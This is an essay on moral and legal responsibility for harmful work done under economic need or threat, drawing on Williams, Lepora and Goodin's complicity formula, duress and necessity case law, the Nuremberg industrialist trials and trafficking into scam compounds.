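George's need alone would hardly justify making these weapons more effective. His family is under strain, but his wife's wages support them, and the weapons could kill a great many people. The older chemist's argument is stronger because, if it is right, George would help the possible victims as well as his family by taking the job. Utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever has the best consequences for everyone's happiness, seems to imply that he should accept. Williams thinks that utilitarianism even makes this answer obvious, and that it is the wrong answer in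 George's case.

Williams's reason is that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do, as opposed to what other people do. If the rival takes the job and works hard at it, that is the rival's doing. George has built part of his life around certain convictions. If he must abandon them whenever someone else's plans change the consequences, his actions no longer come from those convictions, and Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity. In a companion example, a captain will have twenty prisoners shot unless a visitor called Jim agrees to shoot one of them. Williams remarks that if Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, "like most who use that phrase".

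Someone might accuse George of squeamishness, since his children would suffer for his clean conscience. Williams replies that this treats George's feelings as merely unpleasant experiences, when they express a belief that the work is wrong. The reply is a fair defense of George, but it is a weaker answer to the concern about his children, who do not share his commitment to opposing chemical weapons and would bear much of the hardship it causes.

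Williams's argument also doesn't show that George would be culpable if he took the job, since it is directed against a theory that says he ought to take it. *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy* distinguishes reasons that require us to act from reasons that only permit us not to. If you could save a stranger only by losing your arms, you would be permitted not to, but you could still choose to make the sacrifice. If his family's need were severe enough, it might similarly permit George to take the job without obliging him to, so that he could accept or refuse it without doing wrong.

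A loss of integrity also can't be what makes weapons research wrong, if it is wrong. The zealous rival would lose no integrity by doing it, and we would hardly think better of him for that. A critic of the research has to base the objection on what the weapons do to people.

Williams also accepts that integrity has limits. He thinks Jim probably should shoot one prisoner to save the rest, though he denies that this is obvious. Jim can see the people he would save, whereas George would be guessing how hard his rival would work. The AI researcher who says she stays to make her company safer is in a position like George's, unless she can point to some danger she is likely to remove.

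### "Someone else would do it"

The older chemist's argument that the laboratory will carry on without George relies on *replaceability*, the idea that a worker has little effect if someone else would otherwise do the same job. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) defends using this idea to choose a career, though not to justify working as a hit man or trafficking children. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation he co-founded, later admitted in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) that it had used the idea as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs and had been slow to correct people who misused it.

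A replaceable worker usually makes at least a small difference. An extra applicant makes it slightly easier for a company to fill its posts and keep wages down, so it may end up employing more people. The person who would have replaced her is also free to do something else, which could be helpful or harmful. The argument that someone else would do the job is least convincing from the AI researcher, because a company that pays her millions presumably believes that the next candidate would be worse.

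Suppose, though, that the worker makes no difference to whether the harm happens. Barry imagines ten people who each dump waste into a river without consulting one another. Any five loads would have been enough to kill Sally, who lives downstream. Barry thinks each polluter is responsible for her death and owes compensation. If they could all escape responsibility by pointing to the others, nobody would be responsible.

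Barry thinks that making no difference weakens the reasons against contributing to harm. One of the polluters, Susan, knows that the others will dump enough waste to kill Sally anyway. Susan may add her own waste if doing so would save two other people, though she could not if her load were the one that killed Sally. Saving herself a trip to the town dump is not a good enough reason. Barry is unsure whether she may dump the waste if she needs to do so to keep her job, but he allows that she might be justified. She would still owe compensation for the harm.

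If a dozen people are waiting for the packer's job and she has no other, she is in much the same position as Susan. The packer may be justified in keeping the job, but she may still have obligations because of the harm it involves. She can't compensate the animals, though she might support efforts to improve conditions once she can afford to. The captive's victims are identifiable people, and if he gets out, he can at least help investigators trace their money.

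In Susan's case all ten polluters act, whereas in most jobs one person fills the post while the others wait. Barry has a closer example, in which Jill shoots Bob, and if her bullet had missed, Andy's would have hit him. Barry says that Jill still harms Bob. But Bob would have been shot without her, so by the test of giving rise to cost, her reasons not to shoot should also be weaker than usual. Yet hardly anyone would say she may shoot Bob to keep her job, or even her home. How directly a person causes harm therefore seems to matter even when she makes no difference to whether it happens. Replaceability is a better defence for someone who packs the meat than for someone who kills the animals. A critic who gives animals anything like Bob's moral status will think it irrelevant that others are waiting to take the killer's job.

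George can also argue that his replacement would be worse. If that is true, it can help to justify taking the job, but almost anyone can say the same about the next applicant. The argument also requires George to be less useful to the laboratory than his rival would be, because he prevents nothing if he works as hard and as well. But if he works slowly on purpose, he is deceiving his employer and may be sacked.

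A worker who is not going to leave can still reduce the harm she does. Barry uses the term "secondary responsibility" for what a person ought to do given that she won't do what she really ought to do. Someone who is going to fight in an unjust war should still avoid killing civilians. Likewise, a missile engineer who won't resign can ask for a transfer to civilian aircraft. He doesn't deserve much praise for it, but it is better than continuing to work on missiles.

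### Putting the factors into a formula

Lepora and Goodin's formula for complicity brings most of these factors together. With single letters for responsibility, badness, contribution and shared purpose, it is

$$\text{blame} = (R \times B \times C) + (R \times S)$$

Voluntariness and knowledge belong to $R$. In *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, $C$ includes how central the worker's contribution was, how close it was to the harm and whether anyone could have reversed it. $C$ also includes contributions that would have been necessary only if events had gone differently, such as that of a back-up assassin who turns out not to be needed. So a replaceable worker's $C$ is not automatically zero.

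We made up all the numbers in the example scores below. We set $B$ to 0.8 throughout only to show the effect of the other factors. This does not imply that online fraud, slaughterhouses and AI are equally bad.

| Worker | R | B | C | S | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captive | 0 | 0.8 | any | any | 0 |
| Slaughterhouse worker | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.032 |
| AI researcher | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.396 |

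The researcher's score is 0.396, made up of 0.216 for her contribution and 0.18 for sharing some of her company's purposes. That is about twelve times the slaughterhouse worker's score. Financial need explains only part of the gap. If the slaughterhouse worker had no financial worries and an $R$ of 0.9, her score would rise to 0.072, still less than a fifth of the researcher's. Most of the difference comes from the slaughterhouse worker's smaller part in the harm and her working there only for the wages.

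In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) offer the formula as a "decision heuristic", an aid to judgment. Their general claim is that blame is some function of the four factors, and the equation is one specific way of combining them. They call the result *pro tanto* blame, meaning blame for the contribution taken by itself.

The book also limits the formula to people who contribute to someone else's wrong. *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin's short summary of the book, treats people who literally cooperate in a wrong as co-principals, who bear full responsibility for it. The formula therefore suits the packer and the engineer better than the captive, who carries out the fraud himself, or a worker who kills the animals. A low $C$ for someone on the killing line reflects her small share of the industry's output and may not account for the killing she does herself.

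### Why doesn't badness affect shared purpose?

A worker can be complicit without sharing her employer's purpose. Soyo_Kim (2025), in *Lepora and Goodin (2013). On Complicity and Compromise (5) Responsibility for Complicity*, reproduces the book's example of a doctor who prescribes drugs that a woman will secretly give her husband so that she can meet her lover. The doctor does it only for a huge fee, and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to buy another. He does not share her purpose at all ($S$, the degree of shared purpose, is zero), but he is still complicit. Working only for the money is therefore not a defence by itself, though sharing the wrongful purpose would make the complicity worse.

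The equation handles this extra blame oddly, because $B$ multiplies the contribution but not the shared purpose. Suppose the researcher's company is only trying to avoid a parking fine, so $B$ is 0.01, and her other scores stay the same. Her contribution now adds just 0.0027, but her shared purpose still adds 0.18, so she gets nearly half as much blame for the parking fine as for helping to build something that might cause a catastrophe.

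One could answer that sharing a wrongful purpose is bad even if nothing comes of it. That may be so, but wanting to kill someone is worse than wanting to dodge a fine, whether or not either plan succeeds. It seems better to let badness affect both terms:

$$\text{blame} = R \times B \times (C + S)$$

The researcher now scores 0.36 for the possible catastrophe and 0.0045 for the parking fine. The slaughterhouse worker's score does not change. The revised formula still gives substantial blame to someone who enthusiastically supports a terrible plan but contributes little to it.

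Collins and de Haan (2021), in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, suggest a different reason why shared purpose matters more when the results are worse. They distinguish what a person is to blame for from how much she is to blame for it. When members of a group share intentions, influence one another and know what the others are doing, each is to blame for more of what the others do. On this view, a researcher who has adopted her company's aims may be to blame for part of her colleagues' work as well as her own.

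### Is voluntariness a threshold or a scale?

Lepora and Goodin describe responsibility as a threshold but allow that it may also come in degrees. If it were only a threshold, $R$ would have to be 0 or 1. The slaughterhouse worker would then score either 0 or 0.08, and a few more weeks' savings might take her from blameless to fully responsible. A scale fits economic need better, because hardship usually changes by degrees and her excuse should change with it.

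Some people must still score zero, but it is not clear who. Lepora and Goodin imagine that Sam makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. They hold that Jim's act is worse than Sam's but Sam is more to blame, because duress excuses Jim. Scoring the captive zero likewise means assuming that the threat of a beating removes all his responsibility, even though he still makes choices.

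A deeper problem is that $R$ does not compare the hardship a person avoids with the harm she helps to cause. If a beating reduces the captive's $R$ to zero when he sends a fraudulent message, it also does so when the guards tell him to beat another prisoner to death, so the formula would clear him of both.

We can repair this by using required and necessary cost. Let $N$ be the hardship that refusing would cause and $Q$ the most hardship that morality requires the person to accept. $Q$ rises with the gravity and likelihood of the harm and with the person's part in it. For someone who knows what she is doing, we could then set

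$$R = 1 - \frac{N}{Q}$$

as long as $N$ is less than $Q$, and set $R$ to zero otherwise. If refusing would cost the slaughterhouse worker 6 units of hardship and morality requires her to accept 10, her $R$ is 0.4, as in the table. If a care home then offers her a job and refusing would cost her only 2 units, her $R$ rises to 0.8 and her blame doubles to 0.064.

Suppose that a beating is 8 units of hardship for the captive, and that he must accept up to 8 to avoid defrauding a stranger. His $R$ is then zero. If he must accept up to 80 to avoid killing another prisoner, the same beating leaves him with an $R$ of 0.9. That may be too harsh if he is at the limit of what he can stand. Required cost measures how much he ought to bear, so we would still have to ask whether anyone in his position could have borne it.

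## Does the law excuse wrongs done from economic need?

When a defendant says that someone forced him to commit a crime, an English jury similarly asks whether a sober person of reasonable firmness would have given in. The captive could need this defence, because swindling people is a crime. The slaughterhouse worker, the arms engineer and the AI researcher normally break no law by going to work, so they need no legal defence. But for centuries judges have nearly always rejected pleas of poverty, and some of their reasons might also count against workers who have broken no law.

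### Duress

Duress is the legal defence of having acted under another person's threat. In England, the defence depends on these conditions:

- Someone threatened to kill or seriously injure the defendant, a close relative or another person for whom he reasonably felt responsible. A threat to reveal his adultery is not enough.
- He genuinely and reasonably believed the threat, and he committed the crime because of it.
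- A sober person of reasonable firmness would have done the same. The jury can take account of his age, sex or disability, but not of the fact that he is more timid than most people.
- He had no reasonable chance to escape the threat, for example by going to the police.

Even then, he may lose the defence if he freely joined a violent gang, and he cannot use it against a charge of murder or attempted murder. *R v Howe* (1987) concerned a member of a gang that had tortured and strangled a man. The House of Lords, then the highest court, reasoned that even someone in fear of death might reflect that an innocent stranger's life is worth at least as much as his own.

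The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal laws, is more generous. It requires a threat of unlawful force, not necessarily deadly, against a person, which a person of reasonable firmness in the defendant's situation would have been unable to resist. It also allows the defence for any crime, although many states still refuse it for murder.

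Neither version covers ordinary poverty. An employer who tells a worker to move to the killing line or leave threatens her income, and a landlord who evicts her for not paying the rent is usually within his rights. Even a threat of violence does not always give a debtor the defence. In *R v Cole* (1994), a man robbed several building societies because he was afraid of a debt collector. The Court of Appeal rejected his plea, partly because the danger was not imminent and partly because the collector had demanded money but had not told him to rob anyone. By the same reasoning, a man who joins a fraud ring to pay off a violent lender has no defence of duress, even if he is as frightened as the captive.

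English courts also accept "duress of circumstances", in which the danger need not come with a demand. In *R v Martin* (1989), a man banned from driving drove his wife's son to work because he feared that she would kill herself if the son was late. The Court of Appeal held that the jury should have considered his defence. Martin had a defence because his wife's life was in danger, and the loss of the son's wages alone would not have given him one.

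### Necessity and the squatters

Necessity is the legal version of the lesser-evil argument, whereas duress concerns how much pressure people can fairly be expected to resist. The classic English example of necessity, Mouse's Case (1608), closely resembles Aristotle's storm at sea. A ferry carrying forty-seven passengers to London was caught in a storm, and one of them, Mouse, threw another man's casket overboard to lighten the boat. The court held that he had acted lawfully because everyone would otherwise have drowned.

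Under a general rule in the Model Penal Code, reproduced in the encyclopedia entry *Justification*, conduct is justifiable if the person believes it is necessary to avoid a greater evil than the one the law he breaks is meant to prevent. The defence is not available if lawmakers have dealt with the situation separately or plainly meant to exclude the defence.

A starving man who stole a loaf would have an easy defence if the law only compared the evil of the theft with the evil of starving. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought such a man was "totally excused". A seminar handout, *Material necessity* (2013), pairs this remark with an objection from the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale. Hale thought that if need excused theft, property would be exposed to other people's necessities, "whereof no man can possibly judge, but the party himself".

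English judges agreed with Hale. The leading modern case is *Southwark London Borough Council v Williams* (1971), in which people in desperate need of housing moved into empty council-owned houses. They entered in an orderly way and claimed no right to be there. When the council sued to remove them, they pleaded necessity. The Court of Appeal sympathised but ordered them to leave within twenty-eight days. It held that necessity covers an immediate emergency, whereas their lack of housing was "an obstinate and longstanding state of affairs".

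One of the judges, Lord Denning, also warned that if hunger excused stealing, or homelessness excused trespass, people who imagined or invented a need would use the same excuse. Necessity, he said, would open "a door which no man could shut". He told the squatters to appeal to the council and, if that failed, to the government minister. The hungry would have to rely on "the charitable and the good" for relief.

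Requiring an emergency makes sense when a person has time to find lawful help. A slaughterhouse worker who has been short of money for a year usually has that time, while a ferry passenger in a storm does not. But if the worker has already tried every lawful source of help and failed, more time does not give her more options. Hunger that has lasted for months is worse than hunger that began this morning, so it is odd for a court to count its duration against her.

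In his warning, Denning groups people who would falsely claim to be in need with people who would really be hungry or homeless. Courts have good reason to fear false claims, since they can't easily tell them from true ones. A great many true claims would be a serious problem for property owners and the housing department, but would not show that any of the people making them had a bad excuse.

In *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), the US Supreme Court allowed an Oregon city to punish people for camping on public land, even if they had nowhere else to sleep. According to the ABA Journal, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Oregon's necessity defence might protect "those with nowhere else to go". Rosser, in *The New Necessity* (2026), points out that this offers a homeless person little. The fines start at $295, repeated offences can lead to thirty days in jail, and she can raise the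 defence only after the city has charged her, without knowing whether it will succeed.

### The industrialists at Nuremberg

Rich men have also pleaded necessity. During the Second World War, German factories used the forced labour of foreign civilians, prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates. American military tribunals at Nuremberg later tried several groups of industrialists for using this labour, and the defendants argued that the Nazi state had left them no choice.

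In the Flick case, decided in December 1947, prosecutors charged Friedrich Flick, who controlled a large coal and steel group, and five associates with using slave labour. The tribunal found that the government set production quotas, penalised firms that missed them and allocated workers through its labour offices. A manager who objected risked punishment for sabotage, which could mean death. Even the prosecution admitted that the defendants had reason to fear drastic action if they refused.

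The tribunal took its rule from an American textbook. Under that rule, necessity is a defence if the defendant acted to avoid a serious and irreparable evil, there was no other adequate means of escape, and the remedy was not out of proportion to the evil. The prosecution argued that the defendants also had to show a "clear and present danger". The tribunal thought they had shown this, because the secret police were always present and ready to act. It acquitted four of the six men on this charge.

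Flick and his associate Bernhard Weiss could not use the defence. With Flick's approval, Weiss had sought a larger production quota of railway freight cars for one of the group's plants and then helped to obtain Russian prisoners of war to build them. The plant's management had devised the plan in order to keep the plant working close to full capacity.

Alfried Krupp, the arms manufacturer, and eleven of his officials made much the same plea in 1948. *The Krupp Trial*, a report by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, explains why it failed. The tribunal was willing to assume that the defendants had lived under a tyranny, but it held that compulsion excuses a man only if it makes him do what he would not otherwise have done. It found that the firm had shown an "ardent desire to employ forced labour". The defendants were therefore like Frankfurt's Jones, who receives a threat but acts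 for his own reasons.

The tribunal also found that the harm the defendants said they feared was out of proportion to the harm they did. If they had refused, Krupp would in all likelihood have lost his plant at worst, and the others their posts. According to the judgment in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*, even in a concentration camp the defendants would have been no worse off than the thousands of people they exposed every day to starvation and air raids, and there were far fewer defendants than victims.

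The judges also noticed a contradiction in the defence. The Krupp officials said they had been too frightened of the Gestapo, the secret police, to disobey the state, but they claimed credit for defying it to help their workers. For example, when the Gestapo ordered interference with the pregnancies of workers from eastern Europe, the firm was said to have backed a doctor who was unwilling to comply. This evidence shows that some resistance was possible, but it is less damaging than the judges suggested, because a person may quietly disobey one order and still be too afraid to reject the whole programme.

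The table compares the findings on forced labour.

| | Flick's four acquitted associates | Flick and Weiss | Krupp defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sought the workers? | The government allocated them | Weiss, with Flick's approval | The firm was eager to have them |
| What did refusal risk? | Severe punishment, possibly death | No compulsion on the freight-car scheme | Loss of the plant or a post |
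| How did the firm treat the workers? | Relatively well, with isolated abuses | Relatively well, with isolated abuses | It exposed them to starvation and air raids |
| Verdict on this charge | Not guilty | Guilty | Eleven of twelve guilty |

Another tribunal, which tried directors of the chemical company IG Farben, thought the decisive fact was whether a defendant had taken the initiative. In the passage that Mazal Library reproduces, it compared Flick and Weiss with three directors of another steel firm, Roechling, two of whom had arranged with the Gestapo for a court at their plant to punish forced labourers. In the tribunal's view, none of these men had acted from "a lack of moral choice". Two other Roechling defendants had been acquitted because nothing showed they had taken any initiative in the labour programme.

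The Flick acquittals remain open to doubt. The tribunal quoted the rule about proportion but hardly weighed what the four men feared against what the workers suffered. If it had made that comparison, as the Krupp tribunal did, it might have found that the men's fear for their own lives did not outweigh the enslavement of so many people, even though the men treated them better than most employers did. Critics have also argued that the evidence never supported the defence. When it considered a different charge, the tribunal itself remarked that some businessmen had left the circle of donors around Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and were still alive, though it added that they were less prominent than Flick.

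Initiative is a useful test for ordinary workers too. Suppose one arms engineer accepts a transfer to the missile department because he will otherwise lose his job. Another, who needs his salary just as much, proposes a deadlier missile to his managers without being asked. The second engineer's need does not explain his proposal. The same applies to an AI researcher who volunteers, unasked, for a project she considers reckless.

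In the Krupp case, the tribunal weighed the loss of a plant and some directors' posts against the enslavement of thousands of people. It did not weigh a packer's hunger against her small part in a harm, so the case does not show that losing a job can never excuse a wrong.

### Should poverty be a defence?

The American legal scholar Richard Delgado made the best-known proposal for a defence based on deprivation in *Rotten Social Background* (1985). The title comes from a murder trial of the early 1970s, in which the defence argued that the defendant's childhood had conditioned him to react violently to a racial insult. Judge David Bazelon, dissenting in the appeal, thought the jury should have been free to consider this argument. Delgado suggested that extreme deprivation might excuse some offenders, for instance because it had left them with uncontrollable rage or cut them off from the values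 that courts take for granted.

This defence would help few of these workers, because it depends on how a bad upbringing affected a person's mind, whereas the slaughterhouse worker's plea depends on her present options. She may have had a happy childhood and lost her savings at forty, while someone who grew up in terrible conditions may now be a well-paid engineer.

Victor Tadros (2009), in *Poverty and Criminal Responsibility*, distinguishes being responsible for a crime from being answerable to a particular authority for it. He argues that a state that has treated poor people unjustly, and so helped to create the conditions in which they offend, may lack the standing to hold them responsible, even if they did wrong with clear minds. This objection would apply to a government that abolished unemployment benefit and then prosecuted people for taking the only work they could find. One difficulty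 is that a victim, such as a pensioner who lost her savings to a fraud, did not design the benefit system and still has a claim to justice, whatever the government's failings.

Other writers think the needy person may do nothing wrong at all. Thomas Aquinas held in the thirteenth century that someone in urgent need who takes what she needs from another's property is not, strictly speaking, stealing. *What the Old Right of Necessity Can Do* revives this tradition and argues that chronically deprived people have a right to take, use or occupy the material resources they need to survive. Pogge (2006), answering a question from the public, said that people in dire poverty under unjust institutions may well be justified in breaking their society's property laws.

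All of these claims are about property. A right to take bread from someone who has plenty does not include a right to hurt someone for a wage. The captive takes money, but from strangers who may need it themselves, and he hands most of it to a gang. The case of a hungry worker who helps make weapons for use on civilians is even less like that of a starving man who takes a loaf.

Opponents of a poverty defence repeat Denning's warning about where it would end. Rosser replies that society can limit the defence by meeting people's needs. A person with a bed in a shelter has no need to sleep in a park, so the more a state spends on welfare, the fewer people can plead necessity. Rosser hopes that property owners would support more public assistance to protect themselves from such claims. This may be too optimistic, since owners could just as well demand more police.

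Another objection is that a poverty defence would weaken deterrence in the cases where James Fitzjames Stephen thought the law should be clearest. This objection is stronger for moderate need than for desperate need. A man who is about to starve will probably take bread whatever the penalty, but the penalty may deter someone who is merely short of money. A defence limited to extreme need would therefore weaken deterrence less than its opponents fear.

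Critics also say that the defence insults the poor. Most poor people obey the law, and a court that excused a thief because he was poor would imply that other poor people could not be expected to control themselves. Excusing him might even encourage the authorities to watch or detain poor people as a precaution. This objection is serious against excuses like Delgado's that rely on damaged self-control. It does not apply to necessity, because a person who pleads necessity claims that she understood her options and chose the right one. It also does not apply to Tadros's argument, which challenges the state's position, not the offender's capacities.

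Jeremy Waldron (2000), in *Why Indigence Is Not a Justification*, offers an explanation of why courts resist the defence. A woman who kills an attacker and pleads self-defence leaves the rule against homicide intact and argues only that it is too broad to fit her case. Someone who takes food because he is permanently destitute can't argue in the same limited way. A system of property is supposed to distribute resources justly, and if it leaves him with no lawful way to eat, his complaint is about the system as a whole. Judges and legislators committed to that system are understandably reluctant to accept a defence that questions its legitimacy.

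Despite its title, the essay does not claim that the destitute are wrong to take what they need. Waldron says he is not making a hard-and-fast argument against the defence, and that the contrast with self-defence may not morally justify the law's different treatment of the two pleas. He also limits the explanation to more or less permanent poverty. A prosperous hiker who is stranded and breaks into a cabin for food raises no doubts about who owns what. Waldron thinks treating indigence as an excuse is unlikely to raise such doubts either, since a court can excuse a man and still maintain that he should have left the food alone.

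That last exception matters for workers in contested industries. If a court declared that poverty justified work in an illegal trade, it would be admitting that the economy had left some people with no lawful way to live. But it could excuse the worker while still condemning the trade and the people who profit from it. So the political reason Waldron gives for the courts' resistance is no obstacle to excusing her.

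### Legal guilt and moral blame

In practice, courts have to consider more than whether a needy person acted rightly, though *On the Necessity Defense in a Democratic Welfare State* (2023) describes a view of necessity on which that alone settles the legal question. Courts need rules they can apply to people they don't know, and defendants have strong reasons to lie. A claim of duress is already hard for prosecutors to disprove, because it often depends on a conversation that nobody else heard. A claim of poverty would raise further questions about savings, relatives, job applications and benefits.

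The slaughterhouse worker's sister may know exactly how little money the worker had and which employers turned the worker down. She can also excuse the worker without setting a rule that other people will exploit. Denning's fear that people would invent needs therefore gives her no reason to blame the worker.

Some of the law's reasons also apply to moral blame, because they concern the victims rather than problems of proof or abuse of the defence. *Howe* holds that an innocent stranger's life is worth as much as the defendant's own, and the Krupp judgment compares the loss of the directors' posts with the forced labourers' suffering. If the slaughterhouse or the arms factory wrongs others as gravely as its critics believe, a worker has to take the same kind of comparison seriously, even though no court will ever make it.

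A court can also refuse someone a defence while believing that he deserves little blame, because a jury must convict or acquit, and most of the adjustment for degrees of blame happens at sentencing. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten their cabin boy were convicted of murder, although they would probably have starved otherwise. Lord Coleridge conceded in his judgment that judges often set up "standards we cannot reach ourselves". The death sentence was mandatory, but the Crown reduced it to six months in prison. The Flick tribunal likewise counted fear of reprisals in mitigation for men it had convicted.

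Lenient treatment is not always evidence that someone was less to blame. In 1951 the American High Commissioner in Germany released Alfried Krupp and returned his property, but this hardly shows that Krupp was less to blame than the tribunal had thought. The absence of a conviction does not prove that someone is blameless either. The Krupp tribunal would have acquitted any defendant whose evidence of necessity raised a reasonable doubt, and many people who do serious harm never break a law. An arms engineer whose missiles go to a brutal regime may have a valid export licence for each one, but that does not rebut the criticism that he should have taken one of his other job offers.

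## How are people judged who took part under threat of violence?

Of our four workers, the captive in the fraud compound has the best excuse, since guards will beat him if he stops writing to his victims. But a threat excuses only what a person does because of it, and some courts hold that even a threat of death does not excuse killing.

### What counts as forced labour

The International Labour Organization adopted a convention against forced labour in 1930, and courts still use its definition. Work is forced if someone demands it "under the menace of any penalty" and the worker did not volunteer for it. A captive who works under threat of violence meets both conditions. Many conscripts would too, but the convention exempts compulsory military service.

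Economic need fits the definition less well, because hunger is not a penalty that anyone threatens. In a 2007 survey, the committee of experts that checks how governments apply ILO conventions held that the need to earn a living matters only in combination with something for which the employer or the state is responsible. It discussed factories whose workers had to do illegal amounts of overtime to earn the minimum wage or keep their jobs. They could refuse in theory, but the committee thought that an employer who exploits their weakness in this way is imposing work under the menace of a penalty. By that standard, the slaughterhouse worker is not in forced labour merely because she is poor. She might be if the manager paid her so little that she had to work unlawful hours to earn the minimum wage, and threatened to sack her if she refused.

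A worker can also agree to a job and still end up in forced labour. The leading European case is the European Court of Human Rights' *Chowdury and Others v. Greece* (2017). In late 2012 and early 2013, Bangladeshi migrants without work permits took jobs on a strawberry farm in the Peloponnese for a promised €22 for seven hours and €3 for each extra hour, less €3 a day for food. The men picked fruit from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. under armed guards and slept in shacks without toilets or running water. The employers never paid the agreed wages and told the men they would get the money only if they kept working. The men went on strike three times. When a crowd of them went to demand their pay in April 2013, a guard opened fire and seriously injured thirty.

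A Greek court convicted two men over the shooting but acquitted all four defendants of trafficking. It reasoned that the workers had known and accepted the terms, that they could go shopping and play cricket in their free time, and that most said they would have stayed if the employers had paid them. It did not believe that the employers had threatened to kill the workers, because it thought men who feared for their lives would have left at once, whatever the farm owed them.

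The European court disagreed, holding that workers do not offer themselves voluntarily if an employer takes advantage of their vulnerability to exploit them, and that their consent at the start does not rule out forced labour. The unpaid wages also made it harder to leave, because the men stood to lose more with every day they worked. At the promised rate, a man would have earned €34 for a twelve-hour day after food, so leaving after a hundred days would have meant losing €3,400. Leaving would also have made arrest and deportation more likely. Servitude requires the victim to feel that his condition is permanent, so the court did not apply the term to these seasonal workers. According to the AIRE Centre's *Joint statement on Chowdury and others v Greece* (2017), Greece had to pay each man who took part in the case up to €16,000.

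The men could strike to demand their wages and still have no acceptable way of leaving without them. An analysis of the case by the UN's drugs and crime office, UNODC, nevertheless lists the strikes among the facts that suggested the workers could say no.

These men picked strawberries, which harms no one, so nobody had to ask whether they were to blame. Some workers in the fraud compounds of Southeast Asia also agreed to work and were then held captive, but the work they did there ruined strangers financially.

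### The fraud compounds

OHCHR's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia*, a news item from the UN human rights office, reports 2023 estimates that gangs might be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. Mishra's *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia's multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (2026) summarises a later, longer study by the same office, *A Wicked Problem* (2026). According to that summary, at least 300,000 people work in the region's scam operations, and the trafficking victims come from at least 66 countries. The 300,000 figure includes everyone who works there, so it does not show how many are captives.

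Most of the captives went looking for work. In a presentation, Sauberli (2026), a migration adviser at the human rights office, names economic pressure and a lack of alternatives as part of the recruitment process. Recruiters advertise well-paid, legitimate jobs abroad. When the recruits arrive, managers confiscate their passports and often give them contracts with impossible profit targets. Fines and deductions then turn the promised salary into a debt. One Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid being fined, beaten or sold to another compound. A Sri Lankan said that missing monthly targets was punished with hours of immersion in a "water prison". Some gangs abuse a captive on video calls to his relatives until they pay a ransom.

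A lawyer assessing a plea of duress might ask why a captive did not go to the police. Some survivors told the UN they had seen police enter the compounds and take money from the managers. A captive who has seen this has good reason to think that reporting the gang would only get him beaten again.

His excuse still has limits. The threat explains why the Thai survivor defrauded people, but it would not explain everything a man in his position might do. Suppose another captive meets his target by noon and keeps defrauding people because he has come to enjoy it. He is then acting for his own reasons, like Frankfurt's Jones. If he keeps going because he is afraid of missing tomorrow's target, the threat still explains what he does. An outsider could not tell from his messages which reason he had.

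### Captives and willing staff

It is also hard to tell which of the people at the desks are captives. Three men may sit side by side and send the same messages. The first answered an advertisement for a hotel job and has never been able to leave. The second knew that the work was dishonest but did not expect locked gates. The third came for the commission and can go home when he likes. After a raid, all three have reason to say they were prisoners. Bruises do not prove that a man was a captive, because a gang may also beat willing recruits. A man's position can also change, as it did on the strawberry farm, for example if the gang takes a willing recruit's passport in his second month.

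Cases like the second man's are not rare. According to Mishra, even recruits who may have known they were going to dubious online jobs did not expect detention or violence. He may be to blame for his first frauds, and his early willingness is evidence about his character, but it does not show that he could have stopped once guards kept him from leaving.

Recent raids have forced governments to make these distinctions quickly. An operation on the border between Thailand and Myanmar in February 2025 released about 7,000 people. In October 2025 Myanmar's army raided KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, and more than a thousand people fled into Thailand. That month South Korea flew home 64 citizens whom Cambodia had detained over online scams. Its national security adviser said the detainees included both voluntary and involuntary participants, and the police investigated them as suspects.

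Prosecutors have an easier moral case against the people who run the industry. In October 2025 the United States charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of a Cambodian conglomerate, with running forced-labour scam compounds, which his company denied. Cambodia arrested him in January 2026 and sent him to China. That month China executed eleven people linked to a family-run gang that had run compounds in northern Myanmar. Closing a compound does not always free the people in it, because gangs often move and start again.

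### Sparing the victims from punishment

Many people who get out of a scam compound face detention, fines for breaking visa rules or prosecution for the frauds. UN officials object that this punishes trafficking victims for what their captors made them do. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said of people coerced into the work, "They are victims. They are not criminals," in a statement reproduced in Scoop's *Hundreds Of Thousands Trafficked To Work As Online Scammers In SE Asia*. He added that the people the industry defrauds are also victims.

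Someone who suffers one wrong can commit another, so the captive's status as a victim does not by itself show that he is blameless. The case for sparing him from punishment depends on his having committed the fraud because of what the gang did to him. The Council of Europe's 2005 convention against trafficking likewise requires states to make it possible not to punish victims for unlawful acts, to the extent that they were compelled to take part.

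The definition of trafficking in the European Database of Asylum Law's *Chowdury and Others v Greece* (2017) covers exploiting a person's criminal activities as well as their labour. Under this definition, a person is vulnerable if they have "no real or acceptable alternative" to submitting to the abuse. This is close to Olsaretti's test of voluntary choice, except that the person must be submitting to abuse by someone else.

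In England and Wales, section 45 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015 turns the principle into a defence. An adult is not guilty of an offence if all of these are true:

- He did the act because he was under compulsion to do it.
- The compulsion was attributable to slavery or to exploitation of a kind that the Act covers.
- A reasonable person in his situation, of the same age and sex and with any illness or disability he has, would have had no realistic alternative.

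A child has a defence if the act was a direct consequence of the slavery or exploitation and a reasonable person in the child's situation would have done it. The child does not have to prove compulsion. Once a defendant has produced some evidence for the defence, the prosecution must disprove it.

Section 45 is easier to satisfy than duress because it does not require a threat of death or serious injury, and the compulsion may come from the person's circumstances. A former captive who still owes money to his traffickers might therefore qualify. But the circumstances must result from slavery or exploitation, so the slaughterhouse worker's rent arrears would not count unless somebody had exploited her in one of the ways the Act describes.

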